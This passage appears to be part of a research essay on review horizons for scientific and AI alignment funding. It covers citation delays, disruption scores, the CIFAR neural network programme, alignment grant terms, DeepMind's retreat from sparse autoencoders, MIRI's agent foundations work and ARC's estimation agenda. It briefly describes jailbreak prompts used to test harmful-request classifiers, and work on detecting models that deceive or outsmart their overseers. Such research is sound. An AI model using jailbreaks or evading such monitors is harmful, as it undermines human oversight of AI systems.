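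Other counts support the view that important work rarely goes unnoticed for long. According to *Forsaking your own* (2025), Glänzel and Garfield examined about half a million papers from 1980 and concluded that nearly all significant research is well cited within three to five years. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) estimates that about one in a thousand papers with few or no citations in their first five years becomes a sleeping beauty. In physics, *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) identified 989,205 papers with no citations in their first five years. Only 52 of them, or one in 19,000, averaged at least five citations a year over the next two years. That count misses papers whose citations took off later, but even if the true number were a hundred times higher, only about one in 190 of these papers would have been recognized late.

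The famous cases of late recognition are a poor argument for longer grants. No funder could have waited 101 years for Pearson's paper to be recognized, and extending a five-year grant to seven would have made no difference. Low citation counts can also understate a paper's use, since people may learn a method from a textbook and never cite the original.

### Disruption scores change with time

Some researchers prefer to measure whether a paper replaced earlier work instead of how popular it was. Their disruption index compares later papers that cite only the new paper with those that also cite its references:

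*D* = (*N*₁ − *N*₂) / (*N*₁ + *N*₂ + *N*₃)

*N*₁ is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, *N*₂ the number that cite both, and *N*₃ the number that cite only the references. A score near 1 means people stopped citing the older work once they had the new paper, and a negative score means they mostly cited the two together. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA scores 0.96, while a 1999 paper from the Human Genome Project scores −0.017.

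A paper's disruption score can change sign over time. In a hypothetical example, specialists write the first five papers that cite a new paper. Three of the five also cite the older work it builds on, and ten other papers cite only the older work, so the score is (2 − 3)/15, or −0.07. After ten years, 40 papers cite only the new paper, 15 cite both and 45 cite only the older work, so the score is 0.25.

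In *Dynamic disruption index across citation and cited references windows*, Chen, Bornmann and Bu (2025) measured how often early disruption scores agree with final ones across millions of papers in four fields. With a three-year window, about half of the papers had a score with the same sign as their final score. This rose to 70% with a five-year window and over 80% with a ten-year window. Most of the early shortfall came from papers that had no score yet, because the researchers scored only papers with at least five citations. Among papers that already had a score, the sign was right from the start for over 80%. The test is somewhat biased toward long windows, because the final score includes all the citations that a ten-year window covers.

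Funders that want breakthroughs care more about the extremes. Chen and colleagues could identify just over 60% of the most disruptive tenth of economics papers by the fifth year, and about half in the other three fields. Individual papers' scores can take much longer to stabilise. *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* (2023) describes four well-known papers whose scores an earlier study had tracked. One score took five years to stabilise, and two still seemed to be changing after 15.

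The choice of window can reverse a general finding. An influential 2019 study found that small teams produce more disruptive papers than large ones. Petersen and colleagues later found the opposite after adjusting for other differences between papers. According to Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*, Petersen's result depends on a five-year window, and the small teams' advantage returns when the window is longer than about ten years. Wu led the 2019 study, so he has a stake in the dispute, but the explanation is plausible if small teams' work takes longer to attract citations.

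### Whether the scores measure novelty

Neither measure captures everything people mean by novelty. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a breakthrough can come from a new observation or instrument, which might require no unusual references. Their score also treats a whole journal as one body of knowledge. A paper that proved a surprising theorem but cited only familiar journals would score zero, and a paper might score well because of a stray reference to a distant field. To limit the effect of stray references, the researchers excluded the least cited journals and counted a new pair of journals only if another paper reused it within three years. The reuse rule gives some credit for later success, but the results were similar without it.

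*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) argues that growth in citations and changes in how scientists cite distort disruption index scores. If a paper has a longer reference list, for example, later authors have more chances to cite something on it, which lowers the paper's score even if its ideas are just as new.

Lin and colleagues defend the index but accept that it doesn't measure innovation in an absolute sense. They argue that it mainly shows whether a paper displaced its most cited reference. In their survey, 20 scholars named disruptive and consolidating papers, and the scores agreed well with those choices. However, Nobel Prize-winning papers average only about 0.1, so an important discovery can have an unremarkable score. *Novelpy* (2022), which introduces software for calculating many of these indicators, warns that their designers rarely explain what concept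 each one measures and that choosing among them is partly arbitrary.

These criticisms weaken the case for replacing citation counts with novelty scores in grant reviews. They weaken the evidence of late recognition less, because Wang and colleagues got similar results with several versions of their measure.

### Neural networks and the Canadian programme

AI researchers most often cite the case of neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between simple units. They attracted great interest in the late 1980s, but many researchers then turned to other methods. In 2012, a network built by Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and the approach soon dominated the field. Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

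The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) had supported this work while it was out of favour. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others proposed a programme, Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, which began in 2004 (CIFAR, 2024). Hinton led it until 2014. CIFAR renewed it in 2008, 2014, 2019 and 2025, according to CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains*, which is also the programme's present name. The first renewal came four years before the 2012 contest, so CIFAR made it without proof that neural networks would win. But CIFAR did hold a review, so the case does not support funding without one.

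The programme was cheap, although its exact cost is hard to establish. Government of Canada (2022) puts CIFAR's core budget at about C$21 million a year, and Brain Canada's *Creating computers that work like the human brain* counts 14 programmes. An equal share would be C$1.5 million a year, or about C$12 million from 2004 to 2012. This estimate is crude because the budget figure comes from a later period and the programmes may have differed in size. It also leaves out the researchers' salaries and other grants.

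That $12 million understates the price of a breakthrough, because CIFAR didn't know in 2004 which programme would succeed. CanHealth (2019) lists other programmes on child brain development, quantum computing and the molecular origins of life. Research Money's *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams* mentions one on gravity that CIFAR has renewed continually since 1986, and reports that most programmes win at least one renewal. At $21 million a year, all of CIFAR's programmes would have cost about $170 million over the same eight years. The fair price of the success lies between the two figures, depending on how much the other programmes' results were worth.

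CIFAR had also backed AI before. CIFAR's *40 years* dates the organisation's first programme, on AI and robotics, to 1983 and credits the programme's researchers with important work on computer vision and knowledge representation. Few people cite that programme as an example of patient funding, though Hinton was a member of it too.

We can't estimate how often patient funding succeeds from CIFAR's story or Capecchi's. Other funders presumably kept supporting unfashionable approaches that never recovered, and nobody has listed those cases.

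It is also unclear how much difference CIFAR made. Hinton told CanHealth that he would never have moved to Canada without it, but that only concerns where the work happened. Neural networks improved greatly once researchers had faster computers and more data, so part of the long wait was for those rather than for recognition. A funder can't shorten that part by being patient, but it can keep researchers available until the computers and data arrive.

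### Machine learning and preprints

Citations may now arrive sooner in AI than in the fields that Wang and colleagues studied. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found that, among papers that had reached 25 citations, the average time to do so had fallen from 1,150 days to about 700. Some of that fall may be an artifact of the sampling, because a recent paper could be included only if it reached 25 citations quickly, while an older one had many years to do it. The field has also grown, so 25 citations may now mean less.

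Researchers in machine learning often post preprints, papers made public before a journal or conference accepts them. This removes the wait for publication but may not change how long readers take to use an idea. *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals* (2026) found that the gap between a preprint's appearance and its citation by journal articles had barely changed over decades.

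Download counts give an even earlier signal. *Benchmark Datasets for Lead-Lag Forecasting on Social Platforms* (2025) reports that early visits to a paper on the preprint server arXiv predicted its five-year citations better than early citations did until about day 50. Some papers got plenty of early attention but few citations later. Early visits also seem likely to favour famous authors and fashionable subjects, so they are a doubtful guide to work whose importance few people yet recognise.

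Lasting influence takes a long time to confirm, even in a fast-moving field. *Crystal* (2026) separated citations that showed real use of a paper from passing mentions, using papers from two conferences on language processing. A 1996 paper that later won an award for lasting influence kept attracting citations that showed real use for more than two decades. The leading papers from 2000 that won no such award peaked earlier and declined faster. This comparison covers only a handful of papers, but a reviewer could have had trouble telling the lasting papers from the others in the first few years.

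### How long a review has to wait

For ordinary work, citations become informative three to five years after publication. *Beyond Citations* (2026), a study of business journals, describes a window of at least five years as standard for comparing journals. For novel work, the minimum is about four years, and a funder needs nine or ten to see most of the citation advantage. In machine learning, two or three years may be enough to show that other researchers are using a paper, but there is no good evidence that novel papers in the field avoid the longer delay.

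These periods begin at publication, but a review horizon begins with the funding. If a project takes two or three years to produce its first important paper, citations are a poor guide to novel work until six or seven years after funding starts. The wait could be longer for a whole programme, since HHMI investigators' lead in top papers emerged only four to five years after appointment. A funder that must decide after one or two years should ignore citation counts and ask experts, including some from outside the researcher's field, to read the work.

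Few citations after five years are stronger evidence, and a patient funder shouldn't dismiss them by pointing to Pearson or Hinton. At the rate estimated for medicine, a funder with 300 little-cited papers of that age could expect fewer than one to become a sleeping beauty. The funder would need another reason to believe in a particular paper, such as a specialist who can explain why the result matters and what has kept others from using it.

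## Early stopping in exploratory alignment research

Alignment research funders list grant lengths of a few months to about two years, so most grants end long before citations could help anyone judge them.

### What funders publish about length and renewal

The largest AI safety funder is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest that relies partly on guesses, estimates that Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, more than six times as much as the next funder. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered grants of $50,000 to $5 million for technical safety research and said that a single project would typically last six months to two years, but it gave no renewal terms. The request may not describe most of the organisation's spending, because the bulletin reports that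 Coefficient Giving usually finds its grants through its own research rather than through applications.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, leads a coalition of funders called the Alignment Project. AISI reports that the project awarded over £27 million to more than 60 research teams in its first round, or roughly £450,000 each. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends 6 to 24 months for most projects and 4 to 6 months for those that AISI funds directly. The funders pay monthly in arrears, after the researchers submit milestone reports. AISI paid the same way in another scheme it opened in March 2025. If a team can't complete its project, the funders hold a formal review and may end the grant or ask for some of the money back, unless the team has "valid reasons".

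The Long-Term Future Fund has mostly made small grants to individuals and new projects. According to EA Funds, which runs it, the fund has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, or about $42,000 each on average. *April 2023* (2023), one of its payout reports, includes a four-month stipend for three people to build a forecasting platform. In a public Q&A in December 2020, the managers said they would renew a grant if the applicant had made "strong progress". They set a higher bar for renewals than for first grants because they were willing to fund projects that would probably fail, but not to renew projects that had clearly failed.

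The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) is closing. Its managers explain in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) that other funders have entered the field and that they themselves want to do other work. The LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, promises money that is "early-stage, fast, and tolerant of failure", typically in grants below $150,000.

| Funder or scheme | Stated length | Stated renewal terms |
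|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 call | Six months to two years for a single project | None in the call |
| Alignment Project, first round | 6 to 24 months; four to six if AISI funds it directly | Extra money possible on request, not guaranteed |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Varied; one example lasted four months | "Strong progress", with a higher bar than for a first grant |
| Transformative AI Fund | None in its launch announcement | None in its launch announcement |

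The new fund's promise to tolerate failure is ambiguous. EA Funds explains that it expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing and a few to achieve enough to make up for the rest. A funder that ends unpromising projects early could say the same, and the fund has not promised individual researchers failure tolerance in Manso's sense.

### When a short grant works like an early stop

A grant with a fixed end date ends by default. To continue, the researcher has to win a new one, and she may have to start applying soon after the first begins. Open Philanthropy aimed to answer a short first application within two weeks, suggested six weeks for writing the full proposal, and expected to decide about two months after that, or roughly four months in all. If a renewal took as long, a researcher on a six-month project would have to apply after two months to avoid a gap in her pay.

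One participant in the Long-Term Future Fund's question session worried that people who couldn't renew their grants would go back to "safe" work in universities or established organisations. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, answered that he was "also pretty worried about this" and that the fund had found no great solution. If an organisation the fund had helped to start grew to a budget of $1 million a year, he said, the managers couldn't assess its work well enough to justify funding it. A refusal to renew could therefore reflect the fund's limited ability to evaluate the research rather than the quality of the research.

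The managers also had no systematic way to check their own judgment. They required progress reports but did not forecast what each grant would achieve. Habryka said that writing useful forecasts about his own organisation took him 5 to 10 hours, too long for a fund that made many small grants. Acceptance rates don't provide that check either. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports that the fund accepted 19.3% of all applications, but that figure doesn't separate renewals from first requests. Many recipients also wanted money only for a single project or a change of career, so counting the grants that were not renewed would greatly exaggerate how often the fund chose to stop supporting someone.

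Small first grants can work well if a larger funder takes over. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* describes a $143,000 grant in August 2023 that started the research organisation Timaeus. Timaeus later merged with another organisation, Resolution, and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest AI safety grant so far. Manifund, which lets chosen individuals give away its donors' money, argues that a few such successes can prove the value of its programme. That would be true if one success were worth more than the total cost of the grants. But a large second grant shows that another funder was impressed, and whether either grant was worthwhile still depends on the research.

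### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Researchers sometimes stop their own work before a funder has to. In 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies how language models work internally, decided to put less effort into sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. An SAE is a second network that learns to rebuild each list from a few patterns out of a very large collection:

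*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *x* is the list of activations, *b* is a constant, each *d* is a pattern the SAE has learned, and each *f* is the strength of that pattern. Almost every *f* is zero. Researchers hoped that each pattern would correspond to one concept a person could understand, so that they could tell which concepts a model was using. In April 2024, Google DeepMind's team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to study their basic properties. SAEs had therefore been the team's priority for about a year or more when it changed course.

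Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who announced the decision, reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with ambitious tasks such as detecting deception, they should already make something new possible. They tested this on recognising harmful user requests. They compared an SAE-based classifier with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each activation and then adds up the results. The SAE-based classifier used only one or a few patterns. They expected this to help, because a classifier with fewer inputs has less chance to learn accidental features of its training examples.

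The researchers trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 of different kinds. Some of the harmful requests came with jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. The training prompts included four jailbreaks, and the final test included two others. The researchers also made harmless prompts look harmful, for example by asking the model only to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters.

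The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new kinds of prompts. A single SAE pattern could not fit even the training examples. About 20 patterns fit them and handled similar prompts, but did clearly worse on the new kinds. The team suspected its SAEs had seen too little chat data, so it trained them further on conversations, which closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did significantly worse when the researchers gave it activations rebuilt by an SAE, which suggests that the SAEs were discarding information the task needed.

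SAEs did help in one way, by revealing formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, which Smith and colleagues then removed. They acknowledge that removing them tilted the comparison slightly against SAEs, since a linear probe might otherwise have learned those differences and failed later. They thought they could probably have found the differences without SAEs, given more time.

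### Several failures together

The team called these results disheartening but not enough to change direction. It also relied on other researchers' negative results in probing, making models forget dangerous knowledge, and steering what models write. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match SAEs on several tasks where SAEs had first looked promising, though it does not rule out that SAEs are useful elsewhere.

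The team might have wanted several results because a single failure is weak evidence against a method. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a valuable method would beat simple rivals on 30% of the tasks researchers might try, and a poor method on 5%. One failure would lower the probability that a method is valuable from 50% to 42%, and four independent failures would lower it to 23%. The failures here were not fully independent, so together they were weaker evidence than their number suggests. Two of the researchers behind the DeepMind decision, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, and both projects tested probing.

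The date of the review mattered too. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* calls its results "substantially more negative" than those the same team had posted a few months before. A reviewer who had read only the earlier post would have had a better opinion of SAEs.

Smith and colleagues kept SAEs as a tool for investigating puzzling behaviour and said they might return to SAE research if someone made significant progress on its main problems. In the meantime, they planned to compare different versions of a model, study models deliberately made deceptive, and interpret models that reason at length before answering.

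### The defenders' replies

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the test did not address the main claims about SAEs. He argued that even an SAE that broke a model's activations down perfectly into understandable concepts might not give a better classifier than a linear probe. Another commenter in the same discussion argued that the comparison was unfair because the linear probe learned from labels for the exact concept being tested, while the SAE had to find its concepts without labels. The model's own concept of harm might also differ slightly from the one in the labels. On this view, a fairer test would have been whether SAEs could predict the model's behavior, such as whether it would refuse a request.

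A member of the DeepMind team replied that people care about recognising harmful intent, so a method that fails at it is harder to justify on practical grounds. He would not have worried if SAEs had come a close second, but the size of the gap suggested to him that they had not found the right concepts. I find this convincing as a reason for the team to spend its time differently, but less convincing as evidence about what SAEs find inside a model, because the team could not tell whether the SAEs had missed the concept of harmful intent or the model had no single such concept.

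Marks also thought the team's conclusion was too narrow. If a simple classifier does a job without anyone needing to understand the model, that counts against interpretability research in general, not just SAEs. One of the DeepMind researchers said he had become less optimistic about the whole field and had done little work of this kind since.

Researchers elsewhere have continued to use SAEs to steer models since DeepMind's decision, although it is still an open question whether the patterns that are easiest to understand are also the most useful. Around the time of the decision, other researchers published work on cross-layer transcoders, a related technique. A member of the DeepMind team praised it as a source of hypotheses about model behaviour, though he still thought it unclear whether such techniques were better for this than ones that need fewer resources. Because other groups carried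 on, DeepMind could learn from their results if it had stopped too early. A funder that stops the only team working on an agenda would have no such results to learn from.

### What a test on current models can settle

The DeepMind team could run its test because a sparse autoencoder is a working tool that can be compared with methods that need less compute. A theoretical agenda may have no comparable test for years, and a reviewer who doubted its premises at the start will probably still doubt them after a year.

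Tests of working tools can also mislead, since today's models may differ in important ways from the systems a method is meant for. One of the DeepMind researchers pointed out that people can currently answer many questions about a model from its inputs and outputs alone, and that this may not remain true. A method that examines a model's internals could therefore perform worse than simpler ones now but become necessary later. Conversely, Open Philanthropy warned that many techniques that might help with early advanced systems would probably fail on more capable ones, because they depend on the AI being unable to outsmart the people overseeing it.

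Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20% of agendas would work on much more capable systems, and that a test on current models passes 60% of these and 40% of the rest. Passing raises an agenda's chance of working later only from 20% to 27%, and failing lowers it to 14%. Measuring current performance more precisely would not change these figures. Under the costs in the earlier review example, stopping the agendas that fail would still yield about 2.6 breakthroughs, compared with 2.4 without early stopping. But that advantage would disappear if fear of the test reduced the share of agendas that would work later from 20% to about 18%.

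### Advice on when to change course

Smith and colleagues recommend comparing a new method with strong, simple alternatives on a task that people would care about even if they had no interest in the method. Marks gives a reason to do this early. He expects that if interpretability will ever be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already.

That rule depends on usefulness growing gradually, as it does for a monitoring tool, which can catch some bad behaviour even when it is rough. It doesn't suit work on a proof that a system is safe, because an incomplete proof gives no protection. Some researchers had hoped SAEs would lead to what Marks calls "enumerative safety", a complete and accurate account of everything a model computes, and a partial account might have been of little practical use for that plan. A reviewer of such work should ask whether the hardest remaining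 step looks more achievable than it did a year ago. Even by that standard, Marks thought people with this hope should have become much less optimistic about SAEs.

Some of the arguments for persistence come from the same researchers who stopped. Smith and colleagues say it is "extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues", and they point to a modest change in SAE training that seemed to reduce one known fault considerably. They suggest choosing a specific fault, working out its cause and testing a fix. This resembles Steinhardt's advice to find out why an attempt failed before ruling out an approach. A commenter in the discussion with Marks went further, saying people should study whatever interests them because nobody can predict what else they might learn. That unpredictability applies to every project, so it doesn't help a funder choose between them. None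 of this advice specifies how many months to continue before stopping.

### Measurable work and weak ideas that persist

Frequent reviews could push alignment researchers towards work whose results are easy to show. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* asks for clearly defined expected outcomes and "clear, tangible outputs", and applications have to pass all five criteria, including originality. The UK AI Security Institute says it has no preference between theory and experiment and accepts research papers as outputs. But a researcher who doesn't yet know what she will find still has to promise something she is confident of delivering.

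Open Philanthropy was more openly reluctant to fund some exploratory work. It set a high bar for conceptual research on AI risk and for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems, and it advised applicants to choose other topics if they could. The high bar did not apply to theoretical work on why models generalise as they do. Yet Open Philanthropy also said that current approaches might all prove insufficient for superintelligent systems. It acknowledged that its list of topics favoured areas its evaluators knew, which suggests that part of the reluctance came from the difficulty of judging unfamiliar work. These policies do not show what researchers would have proposed under different rules.

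Early review, usually defended as a way to stop weak ideas from persisting, works only if it measures something close to the purpose of the research. Smith and colleagues suspect that their field had invested too much in SAEs, and Open Philanthropy, whose call described SAEs as the most widely studied way of finding features, asked for alternatives. Researchers had been improving how accurately SAEs could rebuild activations from a small number of patterns, but *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that this accuracy may be a poor guide to performance on tasks that matter. A funder that reviewed SAE research every year by that measure would have seen steady progress and kept funding it.

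It also helps if researchers can report negative results without being penalized. The DeepMind team published its negative results and moved on to other projects. A team that reached the same conclusion halfway through a milestone-based grant might have to persuade its funders that an idea's failure is a valid reason for not finishing. Some grants have allowed more freedom. *You can talk to EA Funds before applying* (2021) invited people to get in touch if they wanted a long grant with the freedom to switch projects partway through. Researchers with such a grant could decide for themselves to stop a failing project, as HHMI investigators can.

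## Long-running theoretical alignment agendas as case histories

Some theoretical alignment agendas have run for years without a test like the one that led Google DeepMind's team to put less effort into sparse autoencoders. Four of the best known are the agent foundations work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Alignment Research Center's search for explanations of neural networks, Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda and John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions. MIRI and the Alignment Research Center have published the most useful evidence about patience, because MIRI declared one of its projects a failure and the Alignment Research Center changed course in a way that outsiders can now check.

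### Agent foundations at MIRI

MIRI, a non-profit, turned to the alignment problem around 2003 and made agent foundations its main focus in 2013, according to its own history. Standard theories of rational choice treat the decision maker as outside the world it acts on, but a real AI system is part of that world, so people can copy it, alter it or predict what it will do. MIRI's researchers wanted a theory of sound reasoning for a system in that position because they thought nobody could reliably aim a system without knowing how to describe it.

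This work produced Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, among other things, in 2020. A frame is a table in which each row is something the agent could do, each column is something the rest of the world could do, and each cell is the outcome. The agent controls whether a door is locked if one row locks it in every column and another leaves it unlocked in every column. The agent can observe whether the door is locked if, for any two rows, a third gives the same outcome as the first wherever the door ends up locked and the same outcome as the second wherever it doesn't.

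No agent can both control and observe the same fact. Suppose the first row always leaves the door unlocked and the second always locks it. If the third row's outcome has the door locked, it would have to match the first row, where the door is unlocked, and an unlocked outcome would likewise have to match the second row, where the door is locked. Neither is possible. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) defends such work by arguing that researchers often get stuck because they lack a simple formal way to test an intuition.

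From 2017 to 2020, MIRI worked mainly on a different and mostly unpublished project. It sought new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the method that trains today's neural networks by many small corrections. Donors helped MIRI double its research team in the two years to late 2019. That December, MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope left to make it their main work. He didn't know whether to blame their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory itself, but he thought they had moved too slowly for the time available.

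Soares's verdict did not cover agent foundations, which other MIRI researchers had continued alongside the unpublished project. Outsiders could not have reviewed the 2017 project early, because they couldn't read it. A strict funder that relied on MIRI's own account could have stopped its funding in December 2019 and saved at most the $7.4 million or so that MIRI spent in 2020. But a funder's influence lay mostly in choosing whether to support MIRI as a whole. Ending that support would also have put at risk the work on Cartesian frames and on Kosoy's theory, which MIRI considered its most interesting public research of 2020.

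MIRI had received $4.38 million that year from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others, so one funder supplied more than two thirds of the money. In its statement, MIRI judged the project against its leaders' hopes and mentioned no standard set by donors in advance. After the failure, some staff left, some tried to rescue the project and others looked for new directions. MIRI also skipped its winter fundraiser, waiting until it had firmer plans to show donors. An organisation with flexible money could therefore stop its own largest project, though this took three years and did not require convincing anyone outside.

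MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced a larger change in which public communication and policy became MIRI's top priority, though it would still support some technical research. Its leaders had grown more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful about international agreements to halt frontier AI development. The agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, left in mid-2024 to continue its work independently. By the end of the year, MIRI had enough reserves for about two years of the new strategy (MIRI, 2024).

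MIRI hosted agent foundations research for about 11 years and stopped when its leaders lost confidence in alignment research generally. By then, no agreed test had supported or undermined the theory.

### From hidden knowledge to explaining networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded in 2021, began with a problem it called eliciting latent knowledge. If a burglar tampers with a bank's security camera, a model that predicts the camera's footage may predict a reassuring scene even though it has, in some sense, worked out that the footage is false. ARC wanted a way to train the model to report what it had worked out. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes the problem as philosophically sensible but reports trouble turning it into experiments on current models.

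Open Philanthropy gave ARC an early general-support grant of $265,000, and Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center* (2022) records another of $1.25 million over two years. Neither published grant description names a result that would count as failure, though the funder may have discussed one privately. ARC said it would keep working on such problems until it became more pessimistic about solving them or grew large enough to branch out. This is a kind of stopping rule, but it has no date and leaves the judgment to ARC.

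ARC's proposed solution was to find formal explanations of why a neural network behaves as it does. The explanations might be as large as the network and unreadable to people, but a computer could use them. With an explanation of why a model's answers had been good in training, a program might detect when a new answer only looked good. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection.

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's agenda from October 2023 to January 2025 and left sceptical. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he objects that some behaviour has no explanation inside the model. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of what happened in the world, so an explanation has to include that pairing as a brute fact. But an explanation that also includes "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact is useless for detecting deception. He saw no good way to decide which brute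 facts to allow. He also feared that the search for explanations would waste effort on tasks such as deriving the theory of gravity from the model's knowledge that apples fall and the Moon orbits the Earth.

While at ARC, Matolcsi volunteered to write up the agenda for the public, but he never did because he couldn't present it in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Mark Xu, the colleagues with the fullest view of it. Since a full-time researcher couldn't explain the agenda to its leaders' satisfaction after more than a year, an outside panel in 2024 would probably have had to judge it by its leaders' reputations.

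### A test ARC could fail

In 2025, ARC adopted a narrower goal. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC concedes that it previously had no particular benchmark for judging its progress. Its new benchmark is random sampling, the usual method of estimating a network's average behavior by running it on many random inputs and averaging the results.

Sampling is a poor way to estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Its probability is then 10⁻¹⁸, and estimating that by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ inputs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each one separately, using about three million inputs in total, and multiply the results.

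ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that estimating a network's average output from its structure can always work at least as well as sampling. If the output has variance *V*, averaging it over *N* random inputs gives an expected squared error of *V*/*N*. Under the principle, every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, that lets an estimator match or beat this error in about the time that *N* runs would take. The estimator is not allowed to assume that inputs it hasn't checked resemble those it has. It must also answer randomly chosen questions about the network, because otherwise the explanation could contain the answer.

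The easiest case is a single unit in the first layer. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the inputs are independent and follow the standard bell curve, the total also follows a bell curve, with a spread σ equal to the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The unit's average output is then exactly σ/√(2π). For example, with weights of 3 and 4, σ is 5 and the average is 1.99. Estimating this average by sampling would take about 21,000 inputs to get a typical error of 0.02.

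Later layers are harder because their inputs are correlated and no longer follow a bell curve. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) handle this in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* by tracking cumulants, a series of statistics that starts with averages and covariances and then describes finer departures from the bell curve. They proved that for a fixed number of layers and sufficiently high accuracy, their method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers only some kinds of network, but in tests on another common kind, with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The Alignment Project, the coalition of funders that pays in stages, supported the work.

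These tests used untrained networks with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction. ARC expects the next step, extending the method to trained networks, to be much harder, because training can make subtle departures from the bell curve important and the current method ignores most of them. The method is also often slower than sampling on real hardware, because ARC has not seriously tried to optimise it.

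The method is also weaker on deep networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its error is at most proportional to (*L*/*n*)^*K*, where *L* is the number of hidden layers, *n* the width and *K* the highest order of cumulant that the method tracks. With *K* = 3 and the width fixed, going from 4 layers to 64 would make this upper limit about 4,000 times larger.

The new goal has made ARC's progress much easier to judge. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small models, says that matching sampling on one with 432 parameters would be a major research breakthrough. An ARC researcher writes in an overview on ARC's site that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find structure in a network and turn it into a better estimate. He adds that continued failure on simple examples "will be a huge red flag". He also says that nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection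 into a precise conjecture, so progress on this idea, the closest to ARC's original problem, mostly depends on other work succeeding first.

ARC has also opened the problem of untrained networks to outsiders through a contest with a prize pool of at least $100,000. AIcrowd, the host, states on the contest page that ARC's published methods break down as networks get deeper. An outsider who beats those methods will show, at ARC's expense, where ARC's own approach falls short.

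### What an earlier review of ARC would have cost

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gives the agenda about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes the researchers' work obsolete. He thinks that if it fails, there is a significant probability of finding out within 6 to 12 months. He gives less than even odds to the riskier of its two main assumptions, that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it by training. These are a leader's estimates of his own project, but they are unusually specific, and a funder can hold him to them.

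Suppose, with partly invented numbers, that the agenda needs five years and has a 10% chance of success, and that a test after one year would detect half of all failures without ever rejecting a success. The agenda would pass the test 55% of the time, and passing would raise its chance of success to 18%. A funder that stopped after a failed test would spend an average of 3.2 years of funding per agenda instead of five, so it could back about 56% more such agendas for the same money.

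The test didn't exist before 2025, so an earlier review would have had to judge the work some other way. A panel that demanded visible progress in early 2024 could reasonably have ended the funding. ARC first described tracking cumulants in 2022, but it says the change of goal led to the details that made the method beat sampling. Stopping in 2024 would therefore probably have prevented the 2026 result, or delayed it until someone else picked up the idea.

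The same panel could have done better by asking ARC to propose a benchmark and promising to keep funding the work while ARC looked for one. ARC might then have changed course a year sooner. This is speculative, since the researchers may have needed the earlier years to recognise a good benchmark, but asking for a test does much less harm than wrongly ending the funding.

Criticism from inside ARC changed some of its thinking. In the discussion of Matolcsi's essay, another ARC researcher first argued that the group could postpone the problem of brute facts, then conceded that no realistic use in alignment could avoid it. Christiano replied in 2026 that the plan had changed. ARC now expects to explain everything a model does in a purely computational setting, including how much a chess program's chances fall when it loses its queen, and accepts brute facts only about outside data. He called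 the new answers bolder and easier to prove wrong. Matolcsi answered that he was no longer close enough to the work to judge them.

### Kosoy's guarantees and Wentworth's shared concepts

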